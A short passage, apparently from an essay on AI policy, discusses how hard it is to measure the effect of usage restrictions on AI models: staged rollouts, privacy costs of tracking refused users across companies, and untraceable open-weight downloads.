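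A developer could test a new restriction more cleanly by phasing it in across randomly chosen groups of users. Other companies would have to check whether the people it turned away appeared on their services, which would mean sharing information about users, most of whom had done nothing wrong. Even then, nobody could count those who had downloaded an open-weight model, except through the harm they later caused.
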